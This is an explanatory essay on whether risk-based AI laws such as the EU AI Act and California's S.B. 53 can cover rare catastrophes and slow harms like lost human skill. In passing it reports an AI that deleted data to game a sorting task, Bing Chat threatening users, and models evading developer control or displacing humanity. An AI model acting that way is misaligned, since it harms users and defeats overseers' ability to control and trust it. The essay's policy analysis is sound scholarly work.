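# Can risk-based AI regulation capture rare, long-term harms that are hard to quantify?

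## What risk-based regulation is and which harms are in question

Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties on activities with higher assessed risk. For example, a regulator leaves a spam filter alone but spends much more effort on software that guides a surgical robot. Governments have long regulated food, pollution, workplace safety and banking this way, and in this decade lawmakers have applied the approach to artificial intelligence. Critics doubt that it suits two kinds of harm that AI may cause. One is the rare catastrophe, a very severe event with a low yearly probability and few or no precedents. The other is accumulative harm, which builds up through many effects that are not serious on their own. Whether the critics are right depends on what the approach consists of and which feature of these harms makes them hard for it to address.

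### Where the approach came from

Risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers saw a crisis of over-regulation and wanted to put scarce resources where they mattered most, according to Fry's *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025). In 2004 the Chancellor asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, to review how British regulators inspected firms and enforced the rules. In his March 2005 report, Hampton set out a programme to cut the burden on business and urged regulators to become more risk-based, according to the National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008). The government told MPs that Hampton had found inspectors making unnecessary visits to low-risk premises while higher-risk organisations often went unvisited (UK Parliament, *Select Committee on Regulatory Reform Minutes of Evidence*).

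Risk-based regulation developed as a way to divide a limited number of inspectors among many familiar businesses. It appeals to regulators because they can't enforce every rule in every firm all the time, and have always had to choose which to enforce and where. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, point out that the new frameworks made those choices explicit and gave regulators a method for making them. Regulators then copied one another. Australia's financial regulator based its model on the Canadian and British ones, and Indonesia and the Netherlands adapted Australia's.

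Risk-based regulation has American and corporate sources as well as British ones. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, American agencies developed a heavily quantitative version in which officials had to measure a harm before they could regulate it. Companies developed enterprise risk management, an internal routine for finding and reducing their own risks. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), treats the EU's draft AI Act as clearly descended from Hampton's version and warns that laws that use the same vocabulary may have quite different goals.

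### How a regulator sorts activities

Black and Baldwin find the same core steps in all these frameworks. The regulator states its objectives, which define what is at risk. It decides how much risk it will tolerate, a choice that politics often drives in the end. It assesses how likely and how bad an adverse event would be, based on the nature of the business and how well its managers control it. It then scores firms or activities and sends inspectors and enforcement staff where the scores are high. European meat inspection, as Fry describes it, is an example. The objective is public health, the sign of danger is a bacterium such as salmonella, and an animal or carcass that shows a risk is examined further.

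Risk scores can range from a simple traffic-light rating to the fifteen categories that Britain's Financial Services Authority once used. Most assessors recorded only the risk at the time of assessment, but Canada's banking regulator also required its supervisors to note whether the risk was rising or falling and over what period. This may be the most useful information in the file for a harm that develops gradually over years.

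These frameworks define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The AI Act uses the same definition (European Commission, *Article 3*) but does not specify how to combine the two. The usual way is to multiply them, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 counts as an expected loss of $10.

A regulator cannot decide what to do from calculations alone, even perfect ones. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, shows why in *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), using a hypothetical regulator who can deal with only one of four problems and knows all the numbers with confidence.

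| Option | Probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm removed | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator who targets the worst possible harm picks A, the rare, severe problem. One who targets the largest risk picks C, and one who wants the greatest net benefit picks D. Coglianese lists three further principles: avoid excessive cost, avoid unacceptable risk, and avoid making things worse. Under the limits he sets for them, a regulator following any of these three would not pick A, so only one of the six principles leads to that choice.

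That result depends partly on the numbers he chose. If the harm in A were $1,000, acting would remove $100 of expected harm for $55, and A would be both the largest risk and the best value for money. But if its probability were then 0.05 instead of 0.1, acting on A would lose $5. The arithmetic is therefore not inherently biased against rare catastrophes, but the answer can depend on a small difference between two small probabilities, and nobody can check which is right for an event without precedents.

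### The two forms it takes for AI

Soon after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* advised lawmakers to stop defining AI and instead aim their rules at the causes of particular risks, such as applications (e.g. facial recognition) and capabilities (e.g. the ability to act on the physical world). The laws that followed still define AI, but they differ roughly by which of these causes they target.

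The main part of the AI Act sorts *uses*. Its aim, under the European Commission's *Recital 26*, is to fit the type and content of the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. The European Commission describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk.** This level takes in software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in infrastructure and products. Providers will have to assess and reduce risks, keep logs, document the system and arrange human oversight.
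- **Transparency risk.** Chatbots, for example, must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The great majority of systems fall here, and the Act adds no rules for them.

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses in sensitive areas such as employment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The legislature did much of the sorting in advance by writing lists of uses, which it has since both narrowed and expanded. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that only assists users or improves performance, on the ground that the old wording could stretch the high-risk class further than a risk-based approach justified. The regulation also added the ninth ban.

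The other form puts duties on the most capable models, whatever people use them for. A general-purpose model can write a cover letter or explain a laboratory method, so a list of uses does not describe it well. The EU singles out general-purpose models that may carry systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable of them. Their providers must notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

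In the United States, the states have moved first. California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 all address frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which the laws usually identify by the amount of computation used in training. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose comparison runs to June 2026, finds that these laws and their international counterparts require the developer to adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's risks and take steps to reduce them. The state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they define by a fixed number of casualties or amount of damage. They give the developer a good deal of discretion by letting it write the framework, and in that respect they look closer to enterprise risk management than to Hampton's inspections.

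### When there is no probability to use

Multiplying probability by severity requires a number for each, and sometimes the probability cannot be calculated. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from "unmeasurable uncertainty". Kaminski cites him together with John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 of matters with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". A motor insurer deals with risk in Knight's sense because it can predict fairly closely from its records how many of its drivers will crash next year, though not which ones. Nobody has comparable data on the ways a new kind of AI model might help cause a disaster.

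Deep uncertainty is the current term for situations in which experts cannot agree on which outcomes are possible or how likely they are. Disagreement about which outcomes are possible is the worse problem, since nobody can assign a probability to an outcome they have not thought of.

Regulators have always dealt with both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. Black and Baldwin observe that some regulators have many incidents to count, while others deal with events too rare for reliable calculation or with matters that cannot be assigned a probability at all. All of them may still assign scores, and a "high" score looks the same whether it is based on a thousand accidents or one official's judgement. Black and Baldwin caution that numerical scores can hide how unsure the people who gave them were.

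Fry argues that certain AI technologies do not pose risks in the strict sense, because neither the probability nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated. That seems right for some harms, but it would be too strong as a claim about AI in general. An employer that uses software to sort job applications, for example, can count the rejections, compare them across groups and repeat the exercise the next year. The AI Act therefore covers both what Knight called risk, as with job applications, and what he called uncertainty, which includes a good part of systemic risk.

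### Three properties that need separating

A harm can be rare, long-term or hard to quantify without being the other two.

Safety regulators have long handled risks that are simply rare. A lift's safety controller, for example, rarely fails, but any resulting harm is immediate, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from the service records of many similar lifts.

Lung cancer from smoking is a long-term harm, but it is neither rare among lifelong smokers nor hard to quantify. Tumours appear decades after the first cigarettes, which made the harm easy to ignore for a long time, but epidemiologists have still measured the link in great detail.

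The harm from emotion recognition at work is hard to quantify, but it is neither rare nor long-term. The intrusion begins as soon as the system is used and affects everyone on camera, yet there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Kaminski rightly warns that such harms tend to lose out to harms that have been quantified. The EU nonetheless banned the practice, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Legislators can therefore rank a harm that nobody has measured, provided they are willing to make the judgement openly.

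A harm with all three properties would occur if a society handed decisions to AI systems over several decades until it could no longer take them back. The final, irreversible step may be improbable in any given year, it is far off, and there is no way to measure how close it is. The kind of data that would settle the question about the lift would be of little help here.

### Two test cases

Two cases are concrete enough to try against any particular rule.

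The first harm is an AI-assisted epidemic. Someone who wants to kill many people but lacks the skill uses a frontier model to help make a pathogen, then releases it. The model's knowledge is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. It becomes a risk only when there is some likelihood that a person will use it successfully. People could attempt such an attack without AI, so what matters for an AI rule is uplift, the risk that AI adds to that baseline. This harm is unlikely in any given year and hard to quantify, but it is not long-term, because a suitable model could already be on sale and an outbreak could spread within weeks. Every American bill that CSIS compared covers biological risks, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

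The second case is a slow loss of human skill or control. Doctors in a hospital might read scans with AI support until few of them can read one without it. A ministry might let software draft its assessments until nobody on the staff can recognise a bad one. Each step saves time and may well improve the work, and no single event would prompt an incident report. The harm is slow but not necessarily improbable, and parts of it are hard to measure, some more so than others. A hospital could test its doctors with the software switched off, but no similar test exists for whether a ministry still controls its own decisions. Most of the American bills name loss of control over AI as a risk, but readers are more likely to take that phrase to mean a system escaping its operators than an institution losing the ability to work without one.

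### What it would mean to capture a harm

A rule can mention a harm and still do nothing about it, so here a rule "captures" a harm only if it meets four conditions.

1. **The harm falls within the definition.** Schuett calls a legal definition under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that it should have covered. A law that counted only deaths from a single event would leave out the hospital's lost skill, however far the loss went.
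2. **Someone assesses it.** A particular person or body has to judge how likely and how severe the harm is, in words if numbers are not to be had, and has to record how firm that judgement is.
3. **The assessment changes a decision.** It must be able to delay a release, add a safeguard, redirect an inspector or bring about a ban. If a developer would do the same thing whatever the assessment found, the assessment is paperwork. The table in The Regulatory Review shows what has to be in place for this: a stated principle that leads from the finding to the action.
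4. **Someone revisits it.** A date or an event has to reopen the question, in front of a body with the power to alter the rule. Black and Baldwin note that uncertainties can harden into risks as events occur and knowledge develops, and a rule that nobody reopens cannot take advantage of that.

The ninth ban in the AI Act met all four. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The original Act prohibited eight practices and required regular review of the list. As "nudification" apps spread, legislators judged the risk to be severe, and in July 2026 they added the ninth ban, with effect from December. The harm was easier to act on because it was frequent and quick and had identifiable victims. Legislators have no similar prompt to act on an epidemic that has not happened or a skill that fades a little each year.

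## Why rules based on observed risk may under-weight rare and slow harms

Critics give several reasons why regulators who rank activities by assessed risk will rank rare and slow harms too low. These reasons vary considerably in strength. One is a statistical fact that legislation cannot change, and another is mostly about the wording of particular documents.

### A short record is weak evidence about rare events

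If catastrophes of a certain kind occur independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). When none have occurred, statisticians commonly use a 95% upper bound on λ, which is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of ln(20)/T, or about 3/T, per year.

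After three years without a catastrophe, the rate could therefore still be as high as about one a year, and after thirty years, as high as one a decade. A regulator would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to lower that upper bound to 0.1% a year.

The record cannot rule out a rate as high as the bound, but the true rate may be far lower. The probability of three years without an incident is 97% if the annual rate is 1%, and 99.97% if it is 0.01%. Someone unsure which of these rates was correct would therefore be almost as unsure after three years without an incident.

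People still find accident-free records reassuring. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the same one-in-twenty test, nine flights without disaster are consistent with a failure chance of up to 28% per flight.

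Engineers often get round the problem by pooling similar machines. A thousand lifts watched for three years give 3,000 lift-years, and the bound for a single lift falls to 0.1% a year. This works only if the lifts fail independently. A thousand companies running the same frontier model don't meet that condition, because they all share any flaw in the model, and a trick that defeats its safeguards at one company will probably work at the others. In the extreme case they count as one system watched for three years, and the bound goes back up to about one a year. Even those three years may not count as observations of the same system, since developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones.

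Independence would also not help a legislature judge what matters most to it, whether a catastrophe will happen anywhere. If each of a thousand independent systems has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the upper bound for all of them together is still about one expected catastrophe a year. Pooled data can therefore show that a given lift is safe enough to ride in, but can't rule out an AI-assisted epidemic next year.

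Kaminski adds that even a long record of small incidents can mislead, because complex systems tend to produce many tiny events and a few very large ones. She quotes a physicist who imagines a planet where heights follow this pattern. Most people there are really short, but nobody is surprised to see a hundred-foot monster walking down the street. An average height calculated before the monster appeared would be far too low. Kaminski's warning is plausible but unproven, because she bases it on the complexity of AI systems and the people around them, not on data about AI accidents.

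All of this applies to an assessor who has only the record of past harm. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that there is other evidence even about the risk of human extinction from AI. He divides the risk into steps: someone builds AI that is more capable than people, the AI does not share human goals, and it displaces or destroys humanity. Each step has partial precedents. AI already outperforms people in many narrow fields. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all, because that was the quickest way. Humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species extinct. Tokson would estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results.

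Multiplying the estimates is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Errors multiply too, so if all three estimates are three times too low, the product is 27 times too low. The method therefore gives a wide range, and people disagree about how much to trust such figures. It is still better than assuming that a harm with no recorded cases has zero probability.

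### Measurable harms crowd out the rest

Kaminski warns that unquantified harms tend to get too little weight. She points out that a regulator can set a maximum level for a toxic chemical and check whether a factory exceeds it, but has no comparable way to check that a developer has made an AI system fair. She also cites the law professor Daniel Farber, who wrote in 2011 that America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. In practice, that gave the attacks a weight of zero, which surely nobody would defend.

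Measurements do not always help, because they may track the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that many tests meant to show how harmless AI systems are mostly reflected a model's general ability. They also note that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group, and can show that they have done so. The model may still associate that group with worse words and ideas, a form of bias that is harder to detect.

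When a hospital's doctors rely on AI to read scans, managers can count the minutes saved from the first day. To find out whether the doctors can still read scans unaided, the hospital has to take staff off their work for tests and repeat the tests over years. A manager who compares only the available figures will see the time saved but not any loss of skill.

Kaminski acknowledges, however, that risk regulation can be qualitative and that some institutions take unquantified risks seriously. Numbers that look objective also often contain a judgement. When American regulators applied animal studies of carcinogens to people, they settled on a factor of one hundred, which was more a policy decision than a scientific finding. A regulator who accepts that factor has little reason to reject a carefully argued rating of "high" for a harm that nobody has quantified. The bias towards measurable harms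 is probably strongest where a law requires a full cost-benefit calculation, and weaker where officials may justify their decisions in words.

### Harm without a clear victim or cause

*Algorithmic Black Swans*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024), borrows Nassim Taleb's term for an event that is unexpected, has extreme effects and seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt also applies the term to the gradual erosion of political institutions. This stretches its meaning, since erosion isn't an event, but it lets him discuss both the rare and the slow harms that critics have in mind.

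One of his examples comes from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In it, a political marketing system makes each person who sees it slightly less inclined to vote. The harm to each person is small, but if the system reaches two million supporters of one party and reduces their turnout by half a percentage point, the party loses 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. It would also be hard to say who caused the loss, because the result depends on the developer's incentives, the system's design and how people use it.

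Kolt finds that official documents leave little room for this kind of harm. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding text from 2022, puts all five of its principles in the second person ("You should be protected from abusive data practices"). That wording addresses individuals rather than collective bodies such as a parliament or an electorate. He also thought the draft AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, as it stood in 2022, focused more on psychological harm to individuals than on harm to society. The final Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on society as a whole, which closes part of the gap, but only for the most capable models.

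This objection is rather weak when applied to risk-based regulation in general. Kaminski observes that risk assessment focuses on populations more than individuals, and that lawmakers often turn to it because they can't trace a harm to one responsible party. She worries instead that a favourable total may hide a large injury to a few people. A regulator who looks at totals should be better able than a court to notice 10,000 missing votes. When regulators miss such losses, it is probably because their duties were written around individual rights and reportable incidents.

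Rules are harder to write for harms whose causes are unclear. If a ministry can no longer check its software's assessments, the cause may lie with several suppliers, the ministry's own staffing decisions, or both. Someone has to decide whose conduct should change before a legislator can impose a duty.

### Developers do not bear the full cost

Kolt also explains why companies are unlikely to fix these problems unprompted. Suppose a company sells a tool that writes code, and some of the code has security flaws. The heaviest losses fall on people who use the finished software but have never used the tool. They will struggle to trace the flaw back to the company, and each may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If the software is widespread, the total damage could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. Competition also discourages safety work, because a developer that spends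 time on it may lose customers to one that does not.

A company that will pay for only a fraction of the damage its AI causes has correspondingly little reason to look for possible harms. This is a reason to regulate, and by itself it is not an argument against risk-based regulation. It becomes a problem when the law relies on the developer to assess the danger, as the American frontier AI laws do to a considerable extent.

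A company may even have a reason not to write down the risks it finds. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning that an engineer who reports a possible design fault by email may later implicate the company in court. They also cite Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Regulators who want to assess risk from evidence therefore depend on documents that companies have good reason not to produce.

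They propose requiring the documents, having outsiders carry out risk assessments too, and letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its peers. A company with unusually thin records would then look worse in court than one that had recorded its problems and dealt with them. This seems plausible, but there was little experience to judge it by, because none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 gave courts that power.

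### Political attention favours the present

Kolt draws here on another law professor, Michael Livermore. Often no single government agency is clearly responsible for a catastrophic risk. Elected officials answer to today's voters, who gain little from preventing a harm decades away. Officials and voters also find it difficult to reason about low probabilities and distant dates. Economists discount future losses, giving them less weight than present ones, which further weakens the case for preventing distant harms.

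These pressures affect every public policy, whether or not it sorts activities by risk. They also seem weaker for catastrophes than the argument implies. Two American senators, one from each party, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risks in 2022, and several states have since passed laws on frontier AI before any model had caused mass casualties. The argument is more convincing for accumulative harm, because a slow loss of skill is harder to picture than an epidemic.

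### The veto of S.B. 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of frontier models to prevent catastrophes. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. They accepted that the risks might justify such a precaution but thought current evidence suggested otherwise. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and wrote that any approach must be based on empirical evidence and science.

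Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with its author that California should not wait for a disaster. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection was itself risk-based, because he wanted the duties to follow the danger more closely. Casper and colleagues, who criticise the demand for evidence, accept that cost and computing power can be poor proxies for risk, but argue that they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate the systems themselves.

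The demand for evidence is reasonable if it can be met by tests of what a model can do or how easily someone can defeat its safeguards, since these can be run before any harm occurs. If only observed casualties count, nobody can meet the demand in time, because that evidence doesn't exist until the rare catastrophe has happened. The Lofgren letter comes closer to accepting only observed casualties than the veto does.

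The International AI Safety Report, a review by international experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". According to its 2026 edition, AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Casper and colleagues suggest separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is also a good reason to adopt process rules now, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such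 measures and found that in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place, while the US federal government had only one. A year after the veto, Newsom signed S.B. 53, which consists largely of process rules.

This is probably the best available answer to the dilemma, but it is incomplete. Kaminski had already complained that AI risk regulation relied heavily on process and offered few substantive criteria. Unless a law states which findings should stop a release, the assessments may not affect release decisions. The fifteen measures also deal mainly with developers of frontier systems. Those developers' monitoring reports might pick up some wider effects, but none of the measures would require a hospital to test its doctors.

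### The case against acting on speculation

Casper and colleagues are suspicious of people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco's defenders used similar language before Congress in 1965, as did an opponent of climate policy in 1990. Five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong.

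The more serious worry is that a speculative harm can justify almost any rule, because anyone can describe a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh all the rule's drawbacks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with only rough estimates of the danger. Where a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he would choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

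Tokson's answer still requires at least a rough probability, because someone has to decide whether a risk is "nontrivial." He takes that probability from the opinions of AI experts, most of whom, he writes, gave a 10% or higher chance of extinction or something equivalent. Kolt, who is more guarded, warns that pure precaution fails to account for the benefits lost by doing without a technology and may hold back tools that would make AI safer. He asks only that cost-benefit analysis give more weight to the worst outcomes.

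Drafters can partly address the worry by asking anyone who alleges a catastrophic risk to describe how the model would lead to harm and give evidence for each step. For the epidemic, experts can test some steps, such as whether a model gives useful laboratory advice, while an arbitrary catastrophe scenario will have nothing to test.

Others fear that far-off harms will divert effort from present ones. The Lofgren letter criticized S.B. 1047's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", and an official who spends a week on epidemics does have a week less for hiring software. But demanding stronger evidence won't necessarily shift effort back to present harms, because people can hold those to a high standard of proof too. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, who dismissed rules against AI discrimination as "a solution in search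 of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination.

### What drafting can and cannot repair

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the risk-based approach is right for AI but that the EU did not follow it in the AI Act. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported the paper. In his view, the Act ignores the benefits of AI and the downsides of not using it. He also argues that it rests on little empirical evidence, because the European Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with ready-made answers. He objects to the Act's fixed lists of uses as well. They can include a harmless tool for finding duplicate records, which then has to qualify for an exemption, and leave out a care robot that talks to elderly people every day.

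Ebers's criticism of the lists is convincing, and it matters for slow harms because a use that seemed harmless when legislators wrote the list can do damage over the following decade. He rightly wants regulators to reassess systems throughout their lifetime. His demand for evidence, however, would make things worse for rare catastrophes. If every risk category needed solid empirical support, no category could cover the epidemic until it had happened. He also argues that the Act's duties on systemic risk have nothing in common with true risk-based regulation, partly because they do not concern the probability of a particular harm. On that view, a more strictly risk-based law would drop the duties most likely to address the epidemic. Ebers concedes that the approach has trouble with unquantifiable and unknown risks and usually needs other rules alongside it, which is close to what the critics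 say.

Kaminski attributes some of the problems to risk regulation itself and others to policymakers who keep choosing the same few tools. They neglect two older tools that Kaminski also counts as risk regulation. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a medicine off the American market until it is satisfied that the medicine is safe enough, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors in much the same way. Under a licensing system, applicants cannot rely on a lack of recorded harm and have to supply other evidence. Three years without recorded harm reveal little about a rare event, and lawmakers cannot change that, but they can decide who has to act and who has to wait while the evidence is missing.

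The preference for measurable harms is also built into risk-based rules, though less rigidly. Any scheme that ranks activities by score will favour harms that are easy to score, but a drafter can offset this by requiring written judgements on harms that are not. The neglect of diffuse harm is mostly a drafting fault, since a law can define harm to institutions and assign someone to look for it. Excessive trust in developers' own assessments is also mostly a drafting fault, which a law can correct by requiring outside review. Political short-sightedness comes from the legislature, and replacing risk-based rules with outright bans would not avoid it, because the same politicians would have to vote for the bans.

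An AI-assisted epidemic would therefore remain hard to assess even under a well-drafted rule. Much of the hospital's problem is simpler, because a health ministry could require the tests without first estimating any probabilities.

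## Checking which harms a law's definitions cover

Legal definitions of harm usually join several conditions with "and", so a harm that fails any one of them falls outside the law. News summaries tend to lose this structure. For example, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) lists 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon and $1 billion in damage as alternatives under California's S.B. 53. In the statute, the weapon is one of several listed causes, and it counts only if it could lead to the deaths or the damage. The safest way to find gaps is to check one particular harm against the text, phrase by phrase, until the harm fails a condition or meets them all.

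### The American definition, phrase by phrase

Under S.B. 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
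- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislators first set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and later amended it to match California's. Illinois's S.B. 315 is similar, according to CalMatters. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House that summer, reuses most of California's wording.

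The bill defines 22 terms, including "model weight", but not "foreseeable" or "material", so courts would have to decide what those words mean. A foreseeability requirement excuses a developer who failed to think of an outcome that nobody else had thought of either. That is fair to the developer, but it excludes the outcomes that are most troubling under deep uncertainty. The requirement also gives published warnings some legal weight, because a developer would struggle to argue that a harm was unforeseeable after researchers had described it.

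The word "material" is harder to interpret. Suppose one model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of assisting an epidemic that kills a million people, and another has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60. If "material" means "reasonably likely", only the accident qualifies. If it means probability weighed against severity, the epidemic is the much larger risk, with 100 expected deaths a year against six. The US Supreme Court weighed probability against magnitude in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) when deciding whether a possible merger was material to investors, but courts don't have to read an AI statute the same way. The FRONTIER Act mentions probability and magnitude only in its test of whether a developer has reduced a risk enough. A drafter who wants to cover rare catastrophes should put the same words into the definition of the risk.

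The casualty threshold is easy to apply because an incident meets it if there are more than 50 victims. The $1 billion threshold is harder to apply because it covers only property. The FRONTIER Act includes intangible property but excludes a fall in the value of shares. If a cyberattack closed a port for a month and cost the economy $3 billion, most of that might come from late deliveries and lost trade, which the developer's lawyers would argue are not property losses.

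The single-incident condition leaves out far more. If a model enables 1,000 thefts of $5 million each, the victims lose $5 billion, five times the threshold, but no single theft comes near it. A prosecutor might argue that all 1,000 thefts were one incident because they exploited the same flaw. The statutes do not settle this, and similar wording has caused disputes in insurance. In 2004, with billions of dollars at stake, two New York juries disagreed about whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center made one insured "occurrence" or two, because the insurers had not all used the same wording. With a slow loss of skill, there is no incident to count, because nothing happens on any particular day that anyone would call one.

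The list of causes has less obvious gaps. Under S.B. 53, a cyberattack counts if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A gang that directs the model at every step is overseeing it, so the more humans direct an attack, the weaker the case for counting it. The FRONTIER Act largely closes this gap by adding cyber weapons to the clause on weapons, which covers a model that only helps people. Neither text would cover a model that killed 200 patients by giving many hospitals the same wrong dosage advice, because the model would not have committed murder or evaded anyone's control.

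The word "evading" also leaves out the ministry that can no longer judge its software's work, because the software has not escaped from anyone.

Both texts also exclude information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, unless the other source is a foundation model, the broad type of model behind general-purpose AI. This is a sensible attempt to isolate uplift, but it could exclude the help that matters in the epidemic case, where a model's main contribution may be to gather scattered public facts and correct a beginner's mistakes. The FRONTIER Act handles this somewhat better because its weapons clause refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", which can include help with a failed experiment that a textbook doesn't provide.

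### Which models the duties reach

A harm can meet every condition in a law's definition and still not be covered because the law excludes the kind of model that caused it. The computing-power thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the American texts add tests of company size. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed its own thresholds in June in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations to governments.

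| Text | Computation used in training | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Above 10^25 operations, by presumption | No minimum |
| S.B. 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending over three years; heaviest above $5 billion and from $10 billion |
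| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |

A specialised model that designs proteins may matter more to the risk of an epidemic than any chatbot. The American definitions leave it out both because it usually needs far less computation and because it is not general enough to count as a foundation model. They also leave out the hospital's scan-reading software.

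Fixed thresholds go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower a threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise it. Anthropic acknowledges that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall and suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on capability.

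### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, with no minimum size, list of causes or time limit. The Act narrows which harms it covers through its lists of high-risk uses and its definition of systemic risk, which sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the results.

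This definition is much wider than the American wording. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and 1,000 medium-sized thefts through one model are a fair example of harm that spreads at scale. The preamble also mentions harm to democratic processes, but the voluntary Code of Practice, which most large developers use to show compliance, concentrates on a shorter list of harms.

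The definition's condition about market impact is odd, but it follows from the EU having based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market. The condition is unlikely to exclude a catastrophe such as an epidemic, which would disrupt trade. It is more of an obstacle for harms with no visible effect on trade, such as a ministry gradually losing its ability to judge its own decisions. Read literally, the condition is also too easy to meet, because a model can have a significant impact on the market through its reach alone, and a definition of risk shouldn't treat popularity as a harm. An annex to the Act presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model.

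The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" limits coverage more. Doctors lose the ability to read scans because the software is reliable and always available, largely regardless of whether it runs on this year's best model. A harm that an ordinary model could cause just as easily is arguably not specific to advanced capabilities. The standard is also relative to the most advanced models, so last year's model may no longer meet it when a stronger one appears, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

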